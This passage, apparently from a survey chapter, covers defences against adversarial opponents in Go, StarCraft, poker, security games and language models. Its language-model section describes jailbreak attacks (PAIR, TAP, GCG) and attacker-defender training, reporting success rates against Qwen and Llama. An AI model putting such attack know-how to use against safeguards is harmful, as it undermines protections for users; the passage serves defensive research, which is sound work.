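Tseng and colleagues judge a program by three standards. It should not make losing blunders that a person would avoid, training an adversary that beats it should take a lot of computation, and it should be able to overcome its weaknesses by looking further ahead. All the defended programs failed the first standard, and a human expert carried out several of the attacks by hand.

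They did somewhat better on the other two. The new adversary's win rate against the nine-round program fell from 81% to 4% when the program examined eight times as many positions, and more training didn't help the adversary at that setting. Against the undefended KataGo, however, the original adversary's success at shallow search soon carried over to deeper search.

When it searched only shallowly, though, the nine-round program was no harder to beat than before. With the program limited to 256 positions per move, the new adversary was winning over 60% of games after about 500 days of computing on one graphics processor, less than the original adversary needed to learn to beat the undefended KataGo. A program without time for a deeper search would therefore gain little from the training.

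Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to beat them. Because defending against a known attack takes relatively little computing, Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a program safe. Building that collection would require a way to find attacks with much less computing. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one candidate, MADRID, which searches directly for a varied set of situations in which an agent plays badly, without training an adversary.

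Tseng and colleagues also suggest letting the program keep learning while an adversary practises against it, so that the adversary faces an opponent that keeps changing. An adversary that practises on a private copy of the program would avoid this defence.

### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

KataGo has changed a lot since these experiments. In April 2025, its developers added a setting that makes KataGo properly examine both passing and playing on when a pass would end the game. This should help against the old trick of getting it to pass too early, although the developers didn't present it as a defence. In May 2026, they added experimental support for training transformers, according to KataGo's *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026).

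A general-use transformer network followed that summer. AI Sensei, a company that analyses Go games with KataGo, reports in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that the new network is stronger and misreads complicated fights less often. Those may include some fights over rings, but making fewer mistakes in ordinary games is weak evidence that the network would withstand an adversary that looks for the mistakes that remain. Tseng and colleagues' transformer lost to rings, though they say a much deeper one might not. In an undated interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator still lists circular groups among the things Go programs struggle with.

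### Training against a crowd

All but one of the reliable attacks on the defended Go programs used rings of stones, so the programs practised against many versions of one idea. Some training methods keep a population of opponents to try to get more variety.

The best-known example is AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II (Vinyals et al., 2019). It trained in a league with three kinds of player.

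- Main agents try to beat everyone, including stored copies of past players. They meet the opponents that they tend to lose to more often.
- Main exploiters play against the main agents and look for their weaknesses.
- League exploiters look for weaknesses that the whole league shares.

An exploiter doesn't have to be good at StarCraft in general. Like an adversarial policy, it searches for weaknesses in its target, but here the target keeps learning from its defeats. Exploiters also periodically reset to their starting network and search again, which should stop them from refining one trick forever.

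AlphaStar reached the highest rank on the game's public ladder, above 99.8% of ranked players. This is good evidence that a league prepares a program for the strategies people use, but weaker evidence that it prepares one for deliberate absurdity, because a person on the ladder couldn't play thousands of games against a frozen copy. The exploiters' starting network had also learned from records of human games, so their search began near sensible play. Restarting the search doesn't guarantee a new strategy either, since Tseng and colleagues' newcomer rediscovered rings.

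Policy-space response oracles, which Lanctot and colleagues proposed in 2017, make the search for exploiters more systematic. The older double oracle method repeatedly adds best responses to a growing collection of strategies. Policy-space response oracles adapt it to games too large for an exact search by estimating payoffs from sample games between the strategies and training a new network to approximate each best response.

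Each new network trains against the other side's frozen current equilibrium mixture, so the method doesn't stop until a new adversary fails. But an adversary may fail because it got stuck, as happened in three of the nine rounds of Go. The searches also require a lot of computing. The final adversary against the original KataGo used 14% as much as KataGo itself, so seven searches on that scale would roughly double the total.

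Czempin and Gleave tested the idea against new adversaries in two fairly simple games in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022). These adversaries needed more training to exploit an agent that had practised against a population of opponents, and larger populations gave more protection. The defences used in Go likewise made attacks harder but did not stop them.

MAESTRO, another method described in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, chooses the opponent and the setting together, because an opponent that is harmless on one map may be dangerous on another.

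### Adversaries that grow more rational

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2024), Reddi and colleagues varied how rational a single adversary was, rather than using a population of opponents that behave differently. They trained simulated robots to walk or navigate while an adversary tried to destabilise them. An adversary at full strength from the start can make the task too hard to learn, so theirs began by acting almost at random and became more rational during training.

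The method uses quantal response, a model in which better moves are likelier but every move has some probability. In a common version, a player chooses action a with probability proportional to

exp(u(a) / T),

where u(a) is the action's average payoff and T is called the temperature. At a very high temperature the player chooses at random, and as the temperature approaches zero the player settles on the best action.

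Suppose the defender at the three doors normally plays the equilibrium mix. Attacks on A and B then earn 0.75 on average and attacks on C earn 0.5, so an attacker who follows the formula behaves like this.

| Temperature | Chance of opening C | Chance of opening C five times in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | 33% | 1 in 243 |
| 1 | 28% | About 1 in 580 |
| 0.1 | 4% | About 1 in 10 million |

A defender with the hidden fault described earlier always guards C after five attacks on C in a row. In the early, nearly random phase of training, it would meet this situation often enough to lose a few rounds at A and learn from them, but in the late phase the situation would hardly ever arise. The curriculum can therefore repair a fault that a short run of random moves will reveal, provided that later training doesn't undo the repair.

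A ring in Go is out of reach for this method because the adversary takes well over a hundred moves to set one up and close it, which random play would almost never do. Reddi and colleagues introduced randomness to make learning easier, and their robots did perform better and prove more robust than robots trained by earlier methods. But their adversary's odd behavior follows no plan, so it lacks what makes an adversarial policy dangerous.

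### Adversaries that must suit some partner

Rational Policy Gradient, which Lauffer and colleagues used to find the anticlockwise cook, can also train agents. It requires an adversary's strategy to be a best response to something a partner could do. A small game, adapted from one of theirs, shows what this rule does for an agent that is still learning. Two cooks approach each other in a narrow kitchen. Both receive the payoff in the table.

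| | Partner goes left | Partner goes right | Partner sits down |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent goes left** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Agent goes right** | 0 | 1 | −1 |

An adversary whose only objective is to lower the agent's reward will always sit down. The agent then gets a reward of −1 whatever it does, so it has nothing to learn.

Sitting down fails the best-response test, because going left or right always earns more. Suppose the agent always goes left. The adversary may then go right, since that is the best response to a partner who goes right. The agent can respond by going right more often. Training settles only when the agent chooses each side half the time, which guarantees it an average of 0.5 with any partner who passes the test.

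During training, a partner called a manipulator steers the adversary towards such strategies. It predicts how its own behaviour will change the adversary over one or more learning steps, and it is not used after training.

Lauffer and colleagues tested the trained agents in a version of their coin-collecting game in which players can't see each other. They froze each agent and trained two kinds of rational adversary against it. One tried to lower the agent's score. The other tried to widen the gap between the agent's score and the score a second agent got in its place, so it looked for behaviour that a better partner could have handled.

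| How the agent trained | Score in training | Against the score-lowering adversary | Against the gap-widening adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| With a rational score-lowering adversary | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| With a rational gap-widening adversary | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Lauffer and colleagues tested agents with two attacks. The self-play agent seemed safe under the score-lowering attack, but the other attack exposed its weakness. Agents that had trained against rational adversaries held up much better. This is one of the few encouraging results against new adversaries, but the game is small, and the best agent had trained against the same type of attack that did the most damage to the others.

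### Does the rule exclude deliberate absurdity?

In two-player zero-sum games, a rule that adversaries must be rational still allows the most damaging strategy. The rule excludes an attacker who always opens door C, since either A or B would earn more against any defender, but that attacker is harmless. It allows an attacker who opens C five times and then A, because that is the best reply to a defender with the hidden fault.

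The test applies to whole strategies, so it allows moves that look senseless on their own. It also allows much feigned madness in other games. In Chicken, for example, never stopping is the best response to a driver who always stops.

Lauffer and colleagues' rule excludes people whose reasons lie outside the game. In Overcooked, an unconstrained adversary may stand in front of the plate dispenser so that nobody can finish a dish. A cook who wanted the shared reward would never do that, but a rival restaurant's employee might. The rule would miss this employee unless the designer gave the adversary the employee's payoffs. Even then, practising with a saboteur might teach the agent little about how to cook with one. Learning to recognise a saboteur and stop relying on them would be more useful.

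### Training language models against attackers

Language models face a similar problem with adversaries that are destructive but uninformative. Developers usually make models safer by collecting prompts that get round a model's safeguards, training the model to resist them, and repeating the process. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) instead trained an attacker model and a defender model at the same time, so each had to keep adapting to the other.

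1. The attacker receives a request, which may be harmful or harmless, and writes two new versions with the same meaning.
2. The defender answers each version twice.
3. A third model, acting as judge, compares the answers. The defender does better by helping with harmless requests and by steering harmful ones towards safe information.
4. The attacker does better when the defender helps with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one.
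5. Both models learn from these comparisons.

Paulus and colleagues reward the attacker for making one kind of request look like the other. They decided against rewarding it for any failure by the defender because the attacker could then win by making the defender produce gibberish, which would be easy and would teach the defender little.

They then ran three established attacks against the finished defender. PAIR and TAP produce readable prompts. GCG uses the model's internal settings to find text that looks like nonsense. The table shows how often each attack succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

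| Attack | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 45.0% | 7.2% |
| TAP | 48.8% | 10.0% |
| GCG | 61.6% | 25.3% |

These attacks adapt to the model in front of them, so they are a much better test than a fixed list of prompts. But the nonsense strings, which come closest to deliberate absurdity, remained the most successful. An earlier method that Paulus and colleagues compared with their own did slightly better on these strings, at 23.4%. Their own attacker was unlikely to prepare the defender for them, because its training penalised it for moving far from ordinary readable language.

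Paulus and colleagues also trained a defender against an attacker that learned the required format but never got better at attacking. On one fixed set of hostile prompts, the original model gave harmful answers 69.6% of the time. Training against this limited attacker reduced the rate to 16.6%, and training against one that kept learning reduced it to 8.5%. Most of the improvement on these prompts therefore didn't require an attacker that kept learning, though using one roughly halved the remaining rate of harmful answers.

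The researchers tested the defender against the attacker from the same training run, which succeeded on 11.3% of harmful requests. The defender had practised against that attacker throughout training, so a new attacker might do better. The researchers did not freeze the defender and train a new attacker against it, which is the test that defeated the Go programs.

### Seeding the attacks with unusual ideas

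An attacker that stays close to ordinary language may never produce an idea as absurd as a Geneva Coffee Convention. Huang and colleagues, who drew their bargaining strategies from Wikipedia articles, argue that developers could use the same method to find such attacks before adversaries do. They doubt that written rules would be enough, because whoever writes them has to imagine the attack first.

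The seeded conversations were more varied. On a scale of repeated phrasing where 1 means the most repetition, 1,000 seeded negotiations scored 0.47, compared with 0.85 for negotiations that weren't seeded with strategies. But varied wording doesn't guarantee that the attacks test different weaknesses, since the rings that beat KataGo also came in many shapes and exploited the same weakness.

Huang and colleagues used the strategies only to test models, so whether training on them would help is an open question. A fair trial would train sellers on strategies from some articles and test them on strategies from unrelated ones. It would then train a new buyer against the finished seller, because a seller that handles strategies from unseen articles might still lose to a determined adversary.

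A program could protect the coffee-bean seller more simply by blocking any sale below a bean's $4 value, whatever the buyer's story. Training matters more when no such check is possible, for instance when an agent has to judge whether an unusual claim about the goods is true.

### The cost in ordinary play

An agent trained against strange opponents may play worse against normal ones. When Gleave and colleagues trained the runner only against the adversary, it could no longer play well against a normal blocker. When they trained it against a mix of both opponents, the normal blocker won 57% of games, up from just under half before the retraining.

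Peng and colleagues found a much larger cost when they retrained a StarCraft II team against their bystanders.

| | Team's win rate before retraining | Team's win rate after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Under attack | 0% | 80% |
| No attack | 95% | 35% |

Retraining gains 80 points in each game with an attack and loses 60 in each game without one, so it helps overall only if attacks occur in more than 60/140, or about 43%, of games. The runner with mixed training gains about 77 points and loses about 9, so retraining helps overall if more than roughly one blocker in ten is the adversary. These estimates apply only to the adversary used in training. The runner gained nothing against the fresh adversary and still lost points against normal blockers.

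Tseng and colleagues point out that playing well and being robust do not fundamentally conflict in Go, since an equilibrium strategy does both. Any trade-off comes from the limits of the network and its training. KataGo's developers kept the number of special games very low, while Tseng and colleagues used far more because they were willing to give up some ordinary strength.

The conflict is harder to avoid for a language model, because the same words may come from an attacker or from someone with a good reason to ask. After Paulus and colleagues trained Llama 3.1-8B, another small open model, its score on a test of general knowledge hardly changed. But the share of harmless requests written to look suspicious that it answered fell from 98.8% to 69.9% on one set, and rose from 84.4% to 88.0% on a second. Qwen's share fell less on the first set, from 100% to 94.4%, and dropped from 82.4% to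 81.2% on the second. The measured effect of a defence on ordinary users can therefore depend on the model and on which harmless requests the developers test.

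## Experiments in poker and patrol games: using an opponent model at limited risk

An agent can adapt to its current opponent instead of training against odd opponents in advance. It observes the opponent's actions, builds a model of the opponent and shifts towards a best response. In poker and patrol scheduling, researchers have tested ways to limit the risk of this approach.

### Teaching a defender the wrong lesson

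Suppose the defender at the three doors starts with the equilibrium mix, guarding A three quarters of the time and B one quarter, and gradually moves its guard to whichever door the attacker has been opening. The attacker raids B repeatedly to draw the guard there. At first the attacker loses nothing by doing this, because raiding B against the mix earns an average of 0.75, the value of the game. Once the defender guards only B, each further raid on B earns nothing, which is 0.75 less than equilibrium play. But A is now open, and one raid there earns 3, which is 2.25 more than equilibrium play. One raid on A therefore makes up for three raids on B, even if each of them lost the full 0.75.

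In *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried and Sandholm (2011) call this the "get-taught-and-exploited problem", a name from Sandholm's earlier work. People used the same trick to mislead learning programs in the output game.

Ganzfried and Sandholm explain why it is unsafe for an agent to gamble even if it risks only its winnings. Suppose the agent has won $50 in 50 rounds of a game whose value is zero, and for the next 50 rounds it plays strategies that can lose at most $1 a round on average. The $50 appears to cover those losses, but the agent may have won it by luck against an opponent who played an equilibrium strategy all along. Such an opponent gave nothing away, so on average the agent has no profit to cover the risks it takes later.

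They concluded that no agent can depart from equilibrium to exploit an opponent and still guarantee itself the value of the game. They accepted that risk in their own poker program, which modelled the opponent as close to equilibrium as the observed betting allowed, then played a best response to that model.

Ganzfried and Sandholm themselves disproved this conclusion in *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2015), as Jeary and Turrini recount in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023).

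### Risking only gifts

The solution is to count gifts instead of winnings. A gift is the amount an opponent loses by making a move that is worse than equilibrium play against the agent's strategy. An attack on C earns 0.5 on average against the equilibrium mix, compared with 0.75 for equilibrium play, so it gives the defender 0.25. An attack on A earns 0.75 on average, so it gives the defender no gift, even when the guard stops it and the attacker earns nothing.

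The defender keeps an account k, which starts at zero. After each round,

new k = old k + 0.75 − u,

where u is the average payoff of the door the attacker chose, given the probabilities with which the defender was guarding. In the next round the defender may play any strategy whose exploitability is at most k.

After one attack on C, k is 0.25. The defender can now guard A with certainty for a round, perhaps because it suspects that C was bait. The attacker's most damaging reply is to open B, which earns 1. Its total is then 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, the same as it would earn from two rounds of equilibrium play.

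The defender could also use the gift to start exploiting an attacker who seems to prefer C. To keep its exploitability within 0.25, it must not let any attack earn more than 1. It can do this by guarding A two thirds of the time and leaving B unguarded, which frees the remaining third for C. The table shows what happens if the attacker keeps opening C and the defender always shifts as much of its guard there as the account allows.

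| Round | Chance that the defender guards C | What the attack on C earns | Account afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 33% | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 47% | 0.26 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 63% | 0.18 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 82% | 0.09 | 2.38 |
| 6 | 100% | 0 | 3.13 |

The defender doesn't have to decide whether the attacker really prefers C or is using it as bait. An attacker who really prefers C earns nothing from the sixth round on. One who chooses C five times as bait and then switches to A earns 4.37 in total, less than the 4.5 it would have earned from six rounds of equilibrium play.

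A simpler version of the method plays the equilibrium until the gifts it has received add up to the exploitability of a full best response. Here the best response is to guard C with certainty, which has an exploitability of 2.25, so this defender needs nine gifts of 0.25 and changes its play only in the tenth round.

The method can't exploit every predictable opponent. Raids on B earn 0.75 against the equilibrium mix, so they add nothing to the account. The attacker therefore can't teach the defender to abandon A, but an attacker who always raids B keeps earning 0.75. In rock-paper-scissors, all three shapes do equally well against the equilibrium mix, so no player ever gives a gift and the 2011 conclusion holds.

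In poker the agent also has to work out how large a gift was without seeing the opponent's whole strategy. In the version that Jeary and Turrini describe, both players see all the cards at the end of a hand. The agent assumes that the opponent would have played perfectly in every situation that didn't come up, and counts as a gift only what the opponent must have lost through the action it saw.

In *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, McCracken and Bowling (2004) proposed an older, less strict method for when an agent meets an opponent that no model fits. It caps what the agent can lose. The cap rises with the opponent's mistakes and by a small allowance each round, such as 1/t in round t. Over 100 rounds, these allowances add up to about 5.2. The average allowance approaches zero as the match gets longer, but Jeary and Turrini object that this guarantees little in a short match.

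Ganzfried and Sandholm's method needs an exact equilibrium strategy, which nobody has for large poker games. Jeary and Turrini therefore measure gifts against the worst case of whatever strategy the agent already has. Suppose a defender guards A 70% of the time and B 30%, and its worst case is a loss of 0.9, from attacks on A. An attack on B earns the attacker only 0.7, so it counts as a gift of 0.2, even though a perfect attacker attacks B most of the time. The defender will soon have counted enough gifts to take risks against an attacker who has made no mistakes. The guarantee still holds, but it only keeps the defender's average loss from exceeding the 0.9 it was already exposed to.

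### Hedging between the model and the worst case

With the gift method, the agent waits for gifts from the opponent before it takes risks. Restricted Nash response, which Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) introduced in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, accepts some risk from the beginning. The agent solves an altered game in which the opponent must follow the model with probability p and can otherwise do anything. The agent doesn't see which applies in a given round. The solution is an equilibrium strategy when p is 0 and a best response to the model when p is 1.

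Suppose the model predicts that the attacker always opens C. Guarding C then saves the defender 0.5p on average. If the free attacker uses the equilibrium mix, guarding A or B saves 0.75(1 − p), which is more when p is below 0.6. The full solution has three steps.

| p | Defender guards | Loss per round if the model is right | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | A 3/4, B 1/4 | 0.50 | 0 |
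| 0.6 to 0.86 | A 2/3, C 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Above 0.86 | C always | 0 | 2.25 |

The middle strategy gets a third of the possible gain with a ninth of the exploitability. The gift method reaches the same strategy after one attack on C. This match is expected, because Johanson and colleagues prove that a restricted Nash response always does at least as well against the model as any strategy that is no more exploitable.

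They measured the trade-off in two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. They scored results in thousandths of a small bet per hand, and a player who always folds loses 750. One of their opponents was A60, a failed experimental program that loses more than 2,000 to the right counter-strategy. They built a best response to A60 and a restricted response with p chosen to keep its exploitability near 100, then played each response against A60 and seven other programs.

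| Strategy | Against A60 | Worst result against the others | Average over all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to A60 | +2,170 | −701 | −142 |
| Restricted response to A60 | +582 | −45 | +78 |
| Near-equilibrium program | +93 | 0 | +56 |

The best response beats the program it was built for by a huge margin but loses to all seven others. Johanson and colleagues also built best responses to six other programs, and all six lost to A60, one of them by 557 per hand. A terrible player can therefore, without any planning, beat an agent that has prepared too precisely for a different opponent.

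Of the seven restricted responses that Johanson and colleagues built, four did better on average than the near-equilibrium program and three did worse. They did better as a team, with an algorithm choosing among four restricted responses during matches of 1,000 hands. This team won more than the near-equilibrium program did against two competition programs that had not been used to build its members. A team of four best responses did badly against the same two programs.

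Johanson and colleagues typically built a model of an opponent from 5 million hands it played against a player that called and raised at random. A live adversary rarely provides so much data and can choose what to show.

Later work has extended restricted responses beyond zero-sum games. Ganzfried notes that his safe equilibrium generalises the idea to several players and to games where both sides can lose. In *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, Damer and Gini let the agent set its confidence in the prediction separately from the risk it will tolerate.

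### Bets that the program had never seen

In no-limit poker a player can bet any amount, which allows a different kind of odd behaviour. The two-player game has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, so programs can't solve it directly. Jeary and Turrini explain that designers group similar hands and similar bet sizes, solve the resulting smaller game and translate the solution back to the full game. If an opponent's bet isn't in the smaller game, a simple program treats it as the nearest bet that is.

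Suppose the pot is 100 and the program knows only bets of 100 and 400, so it rounds anything below 250 down and anything above 250 up. To stop an opponent from profiting by bluffing, the program should fold to a bet of b with probability

b / (100 + b),

because a bluff's average winnings and average losses then cancel out. That is 50% for a bet of 100 and 80% for a bet of 400.

An opponent with a worthless hand bets 260 into a pot of 100. The program treats the bet as 400 and folds 80% of the time, so the bluff earns 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 260 = 28 on average, when it should earn nothing. With an unbeatable hand, the opponent bets 240 instead. The program treats this as 100 and calls half the time, so the opponent collects 220 on average, compared with 171 if the program had responded correctly. After calling, the program also plays the rest of the hand as if the pot were 300, when it is really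 580.

The two bets work because one is just below and the other just above the amount at which this program changes its rounding, even if neither would otherwise be a good size. An opponent can find that amount by trying different bets.

Better rounding rules reduce the loss, but not rounding at all worked better. Libratus, the first program to defeat top professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em, responds to an unfamiliar bet by solving the rest of the hand, called a subgame, with the exact bet included. Because of the hidden cards, a subgame isn't a complete game by itself.

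The hidden cards make this harder than in chess. If the program assumed a fixed range of cards for the opponent and solved from there, the opponent could bet the same odd amount with different cards and exploit the new solution. To be safe, the program tries to ensure that, for each hand the opponent might hold, the odd bet earns no more than the best ordinary bet would have earned under the original strategy. The opponent then has no reason to choose a bet merely because it is unfamiliar. In tests, solving the subgame this way did significantly better than rounding. The program can repeat the process each time the opponent chooses another unplanned amount.

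### Checking the strategy instead of the model

Newer methods combine the opponent model with exact checks during play. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) sets a fixed limit on how much the agent may lose per hand, on average, if its model is wrong. Li and Huang tested this method mainly in Leduc hold'em, a poker game small enough to search completely.

1. The agent counts how often the opponent takes each action in 12 kinds of situation.
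2. It treats a frequency as unusual only if the whole confidence interval is more than ten percentage points away from the equilibrium frequency.
3. It builds a model that contains only those deviations, each as small as the interval permits.
4. It computes restricted responses to this model for several values of p.
5. For each one, it calculates exactly what a best-responding adversary would win. It plays the strategy only if that amount is within the budget, and otherwise tries a lower p, down to the equilibrium strategy.

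The last step doesn't use the model, so a deceived agent may choose an unprofitable strategy but not one that exceeds the budget. Li and Huang compared the method with several alternatives against 24 flawed opponents, with a budget of 0.15 chips per hand.

| Method | Average gain per hand late in the match | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to a best response after test bets make money | 0.034 | Not measured |
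| Play a best response to the model half the time | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Li and Huang's method | 0.209 | 0.150 |
| Best response with perfect knowledge | 1.169 | 6.11 |

Playing a best response half the time earned slightly more, but its exploitability was nearly 14 times the budget. Both methods used the same opponent model, so the difference comes from how they hedge. Choosing between two strategies by coin toss keeps half the weakness of the more extreme one, while a restricted response hedges at each decision. In exchange for this safety, the budgeted agent earned only about 18% of what it could have earned with perfect knowledge.

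Li and Huang also built an adversary that feigns weakness. It strayed far from equilibrium play across many decisions until the agent began to exploit it, then switched to the best response to the agent's strategy. This directly tests deliberate absurdity, because the adversary made its early mistakes only to change the agent's play. With the budget, the agent lost 0.009 chips per hand over the match. Without it, the same agent lost 1.25 per hand on average and as much as 3.24 on a single hand.

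The budget gives a weaker guarantee than the gift account. An agent allowed to lose 0.15 chips per hand could lose an average of 120 chips over 800 hands to an adversary that never made a mistake. No adversary in these tests came close to winning that much, partly because the agent was slow to rely on any opponent model and so rarely used the whole budget.

### Guards against imperfect attackers

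In patrol scheduling, unlike in poker, the defender commits to a schedule of probabilities, and the attacker can watch for weeks before choosing a target. The two sides may also value the targets differently, so an attacker's mistake can hurt the defender.

Suppose the defender would lose 10 if someone opened door C, although its contents are still worth only 0.5 to an attacker. A schedule built for perfectly rational attackers leaves C unguarded, because such attackers prefer A or B. Against them, the defender expects to lose 0.75 per round. If the attacker mistakenly opens C one time in ten, the average loss rises to about 1.68, so in a game like this an attacker's mistakes can hurt the defender.

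Researchers have therefore looked for more realistic models of attackers. James Pita and colleagues (2010), in *Robust Solutions to Stackelberg Games*, presented COBRA, a scheduling method with two corrections. It allows for attackers who settle for any target that is nearly the best, and for attackers who only half believe what they have observed. If α measures the disbelief, an attacker facing three doors acts as if the defender guarded each one with probability

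α/3 + (1 − α) × (true probability).

With α at 0.5, the equilibrium mix looks to the attacker like 54%, 29% and 17%. Door A seems worth 1.38 and B only 0.71, so this attacker chooses A. The attacker would still prefer A even if the defender guarded it all the time, so a defender who was sure of this model could guard A permanently and lose nothing in the original game. If the model were wrong, the defender would lose 1 each time an attacker opened B.

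Pita and colleagues tested COBRA with 218 people who played 2,960 games as attackers, in settings based on security at Los Angeles International Airport. They compared six scheduling methods under four conditions that differed in how much people could observe. The version with both corrections earned the defender significantly more than the existing methods, including the one designed for perfectly rational attackers.

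*Improving Resource Allocation Strategy Against Human Adversaries in Security Games* (Rong Yang and colleagues, 2011) instead used quantal response, the model behind the robots' gradually more rational adversary. The attacker's chance of choosing a target is again proportional to exp(λU), where U is the attacker's average payoff from that target and λ is one divided by the temperature. An attacker with λ at zero chooses at random. The paper's method, BRQR, estimates λ from people's past choices and finds the schedule that does best against the resulting probabilities.

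For the original three doors, the best schedule against a quantal attacker with λ = 1 guards A about 88% of the time and B about 12%. Its average loss against that attacker is 0.63, compared with 0.68 for the equilibrium mix. But an attacker who sees the schedule and always opens B earns 0.88. If the attacker must be one of these two types, the new schedule is better than the equilibrium mix only when the quantal attacker is more than about 72% likely. In tests with people, BRQR did better than COBRA, the previous leading method.

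Some of the same researchers then questioned whether a model of the attacker was worth having. *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games* (Pita and colleagues, 2012) proposed MATCH, which limits the harm from an attacker's mistakes without predicting them. When an attacker chooses a worse target, MATCH keeps the defender's extra loss to at most a fixed multiple of what the attacker gives up, so a small mistake can add only a small loss. Across 104 security settings, MATCH did as well as BRQR or better in over 90%.

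Thanh Nguyen and colleagues (2013) brought the model back in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*. They kept the quantal formula but replaced the attacker's average payoff with a weighted sum of three things a person can see at a glance:

w₁ × (chance of meeting a guard) + w₂ × (reward for success) + w₃ × (penalty for capture).

A true average would multiply the chances by the payoffs, which people may not do. This model is called SUQR, for subjective utility quantal response. In 11,102 games played by 547 people, schedules based on SUQR did significantly better than MATCH. Security intelligence experts also played, and they behaved more rationally than people hired online. Against them, SUQR still beat the schedule for perfectly rational attackers, but its lead over MATCH was smaller.

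These experiments are good evidence that planning for ordinary mistakes works better than planning for perfect play. They are weaker evidence about deception, because the participants gained nothing by misleading whoever would fit the next model, whereas an attacker who expects to return could. An attacker who raids the three doors at random for a while would give up about 0.08 per raid against the equilibrium mix, but would lower the defender's estimate of λ towards zero. A defender who expects random raids guards only A, so each raid on B then earns 0.25 more than equilibrium play until the estimate recovers.

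That loss is still much smaller than the 2.25 from abandoning door A. A defender who believes a quantal model at least stays near the most valuable door.

### Noticing that the model has failed

An agent can also limit its losses by testing its opponent model as it plays and returning to the minimax strategy when the model fails. *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling*, by Wang, Boularias and colleagues, describes an agent that keeps a set of strategies containing the opponent's real one with high probability. The agent's average payoff then stays above the minimax payoff with high probability, and the agent exploits the opponent more as observations accumulate. A set estimated from past play offers less protection if the opponent can change strategy after the agent has learned the old one.

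Suppose the defender guards C because its model predicts that the attacker opens C nine times in ten. The defender tests this model against a second possibility, that the attacker now opens C only half the time. Each attack on another door is five times as likely under the second possibility (0.5 against 0.1), so it multiplies the evidence against the model by 5. Each attack on C multiplies the evidence by 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. If the defender rejects the model when the evidence reaches 20, a correct model has at most a 5% chance of ever being rejected.

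If the evidence against the model starts at 1, two raids on A are enough to reject it, since 5 × 5 = 25. The attacker gains 6 from them, 4.5 more than from two rounds of equilibrium play. But if the attacker first opens C ten times, the evidence falls to about 0.003, and the defender then needs six raids on A to reject the model. Compared with equilibrium play, the attacker loses 7.5 on the ten visits to C, which is guarded, and gains 13.5 on the six raids. The bait therefore raises the attacker's net gain from 4.5 to 6, because the defender takes longer to reject the model after a long record that fits it.

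One remedy is to never let the evidence fall below 1, so that two raids are always enough to make the defender abandon the model. The attacker then loses 7.5 on the bait and gains only 4.5 from the raids. But the defender will sometimes abandon a correct model.

*SafeAdapt-Poker* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar principle by comparing the opponent's recent actions with its longer record. When the two differ too much, the agent returns to its equilibrium strategy. The agent also has a limit on the total amount its action probabilities may depart from equilibrium over the whole session, and a change in the opponent does not reset that limit.

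The agent played Leduc hold'em against opponents that changed their style at a hand fixed in advance. The bait-and-switch test measured how many hands passed before the agent was again doing consistently better than equilibrium play.

| Method | Hands to recover | Loss measure after the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues' agent | 11.9 | 0.058 |
| OX-Search, a 2024 method that re-solves subgames with an opponent model | 22.5 | 0.096 |
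| Counting the opponent's past actions | 41.7 | 0.178 |

In the main experiment, removing the detector raised the loss against the worst opponent from 0.013 to 0.036 and the average recovery time from 8.9 hands to 24.9. However, these opponents followed a timetable and did not study the detector. An adversary that practised against a copy of the agent might learn to change slowly enough to avoid detection. The agent's formal guarantee would then give little protection, because for a budget B it limits the average loss only to √(2B) times the most that a session can win or lose. Even a small budget of 0.02 allows an average loss of a fifth of that maximum.

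Li and Huang's agent needs far longer to reach its conclusions. They estimate that it takes around 1,000 observations to confirm that an action's frequency has shifted from 10% to 28%, but an 800-hand match provides only tens of observations for each kind of situation. The agent needs that many partly because it monitors 30 frequencies at once and the interval has to clear a ten-point margin.

Most of the gap exists because the two agents use their tests for different decisions. Hu and colleagues' detector determines when to stop trusting an opponent model, so a false alarm only means some missed profit. Li and Huang's test determines when to start trusting one, and an error there exposes the agent to a trap. It therefore makes sense for an agent to abandon a model more readily than it begins to exploit an opponent with one.

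A slow agent misses gains against opponents who really are weak. Li and Huang's agent played 12 opponents that made small errors across many decisions, and it found something to exploit in one of them after 800 hands, five after 2,400 and seven after 5,000. In a larger version of Leduc, they tried three opponents that each made a glaring blunder in a rare situation, worth at least 1.3 chips per hand to a perfect exploiter. After 800 hands the agent was still playing the equilibrium strategy because it had not seen that situation often enough to act.

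## Reports from the field

Unlike the poker agents' opponents, whose flaws and aims researchers had chosen, people who take on a working system choose their own methods. The only record may be a magazine article or someone's memory, but such reports still show what people think of trying against a real system.

The reports cover several kinds of failure. A system may not notice the adversary, which is a failure of perception. It may see everything but misjudge the position, as KataGo did with rings of stones. It may also wrongly predict what the other side will do, or wrongly assume that the other side is honest. These last two errors are failures of opponent modelling, and only they call for a better opponent model.

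### Somersaults and a fir tree

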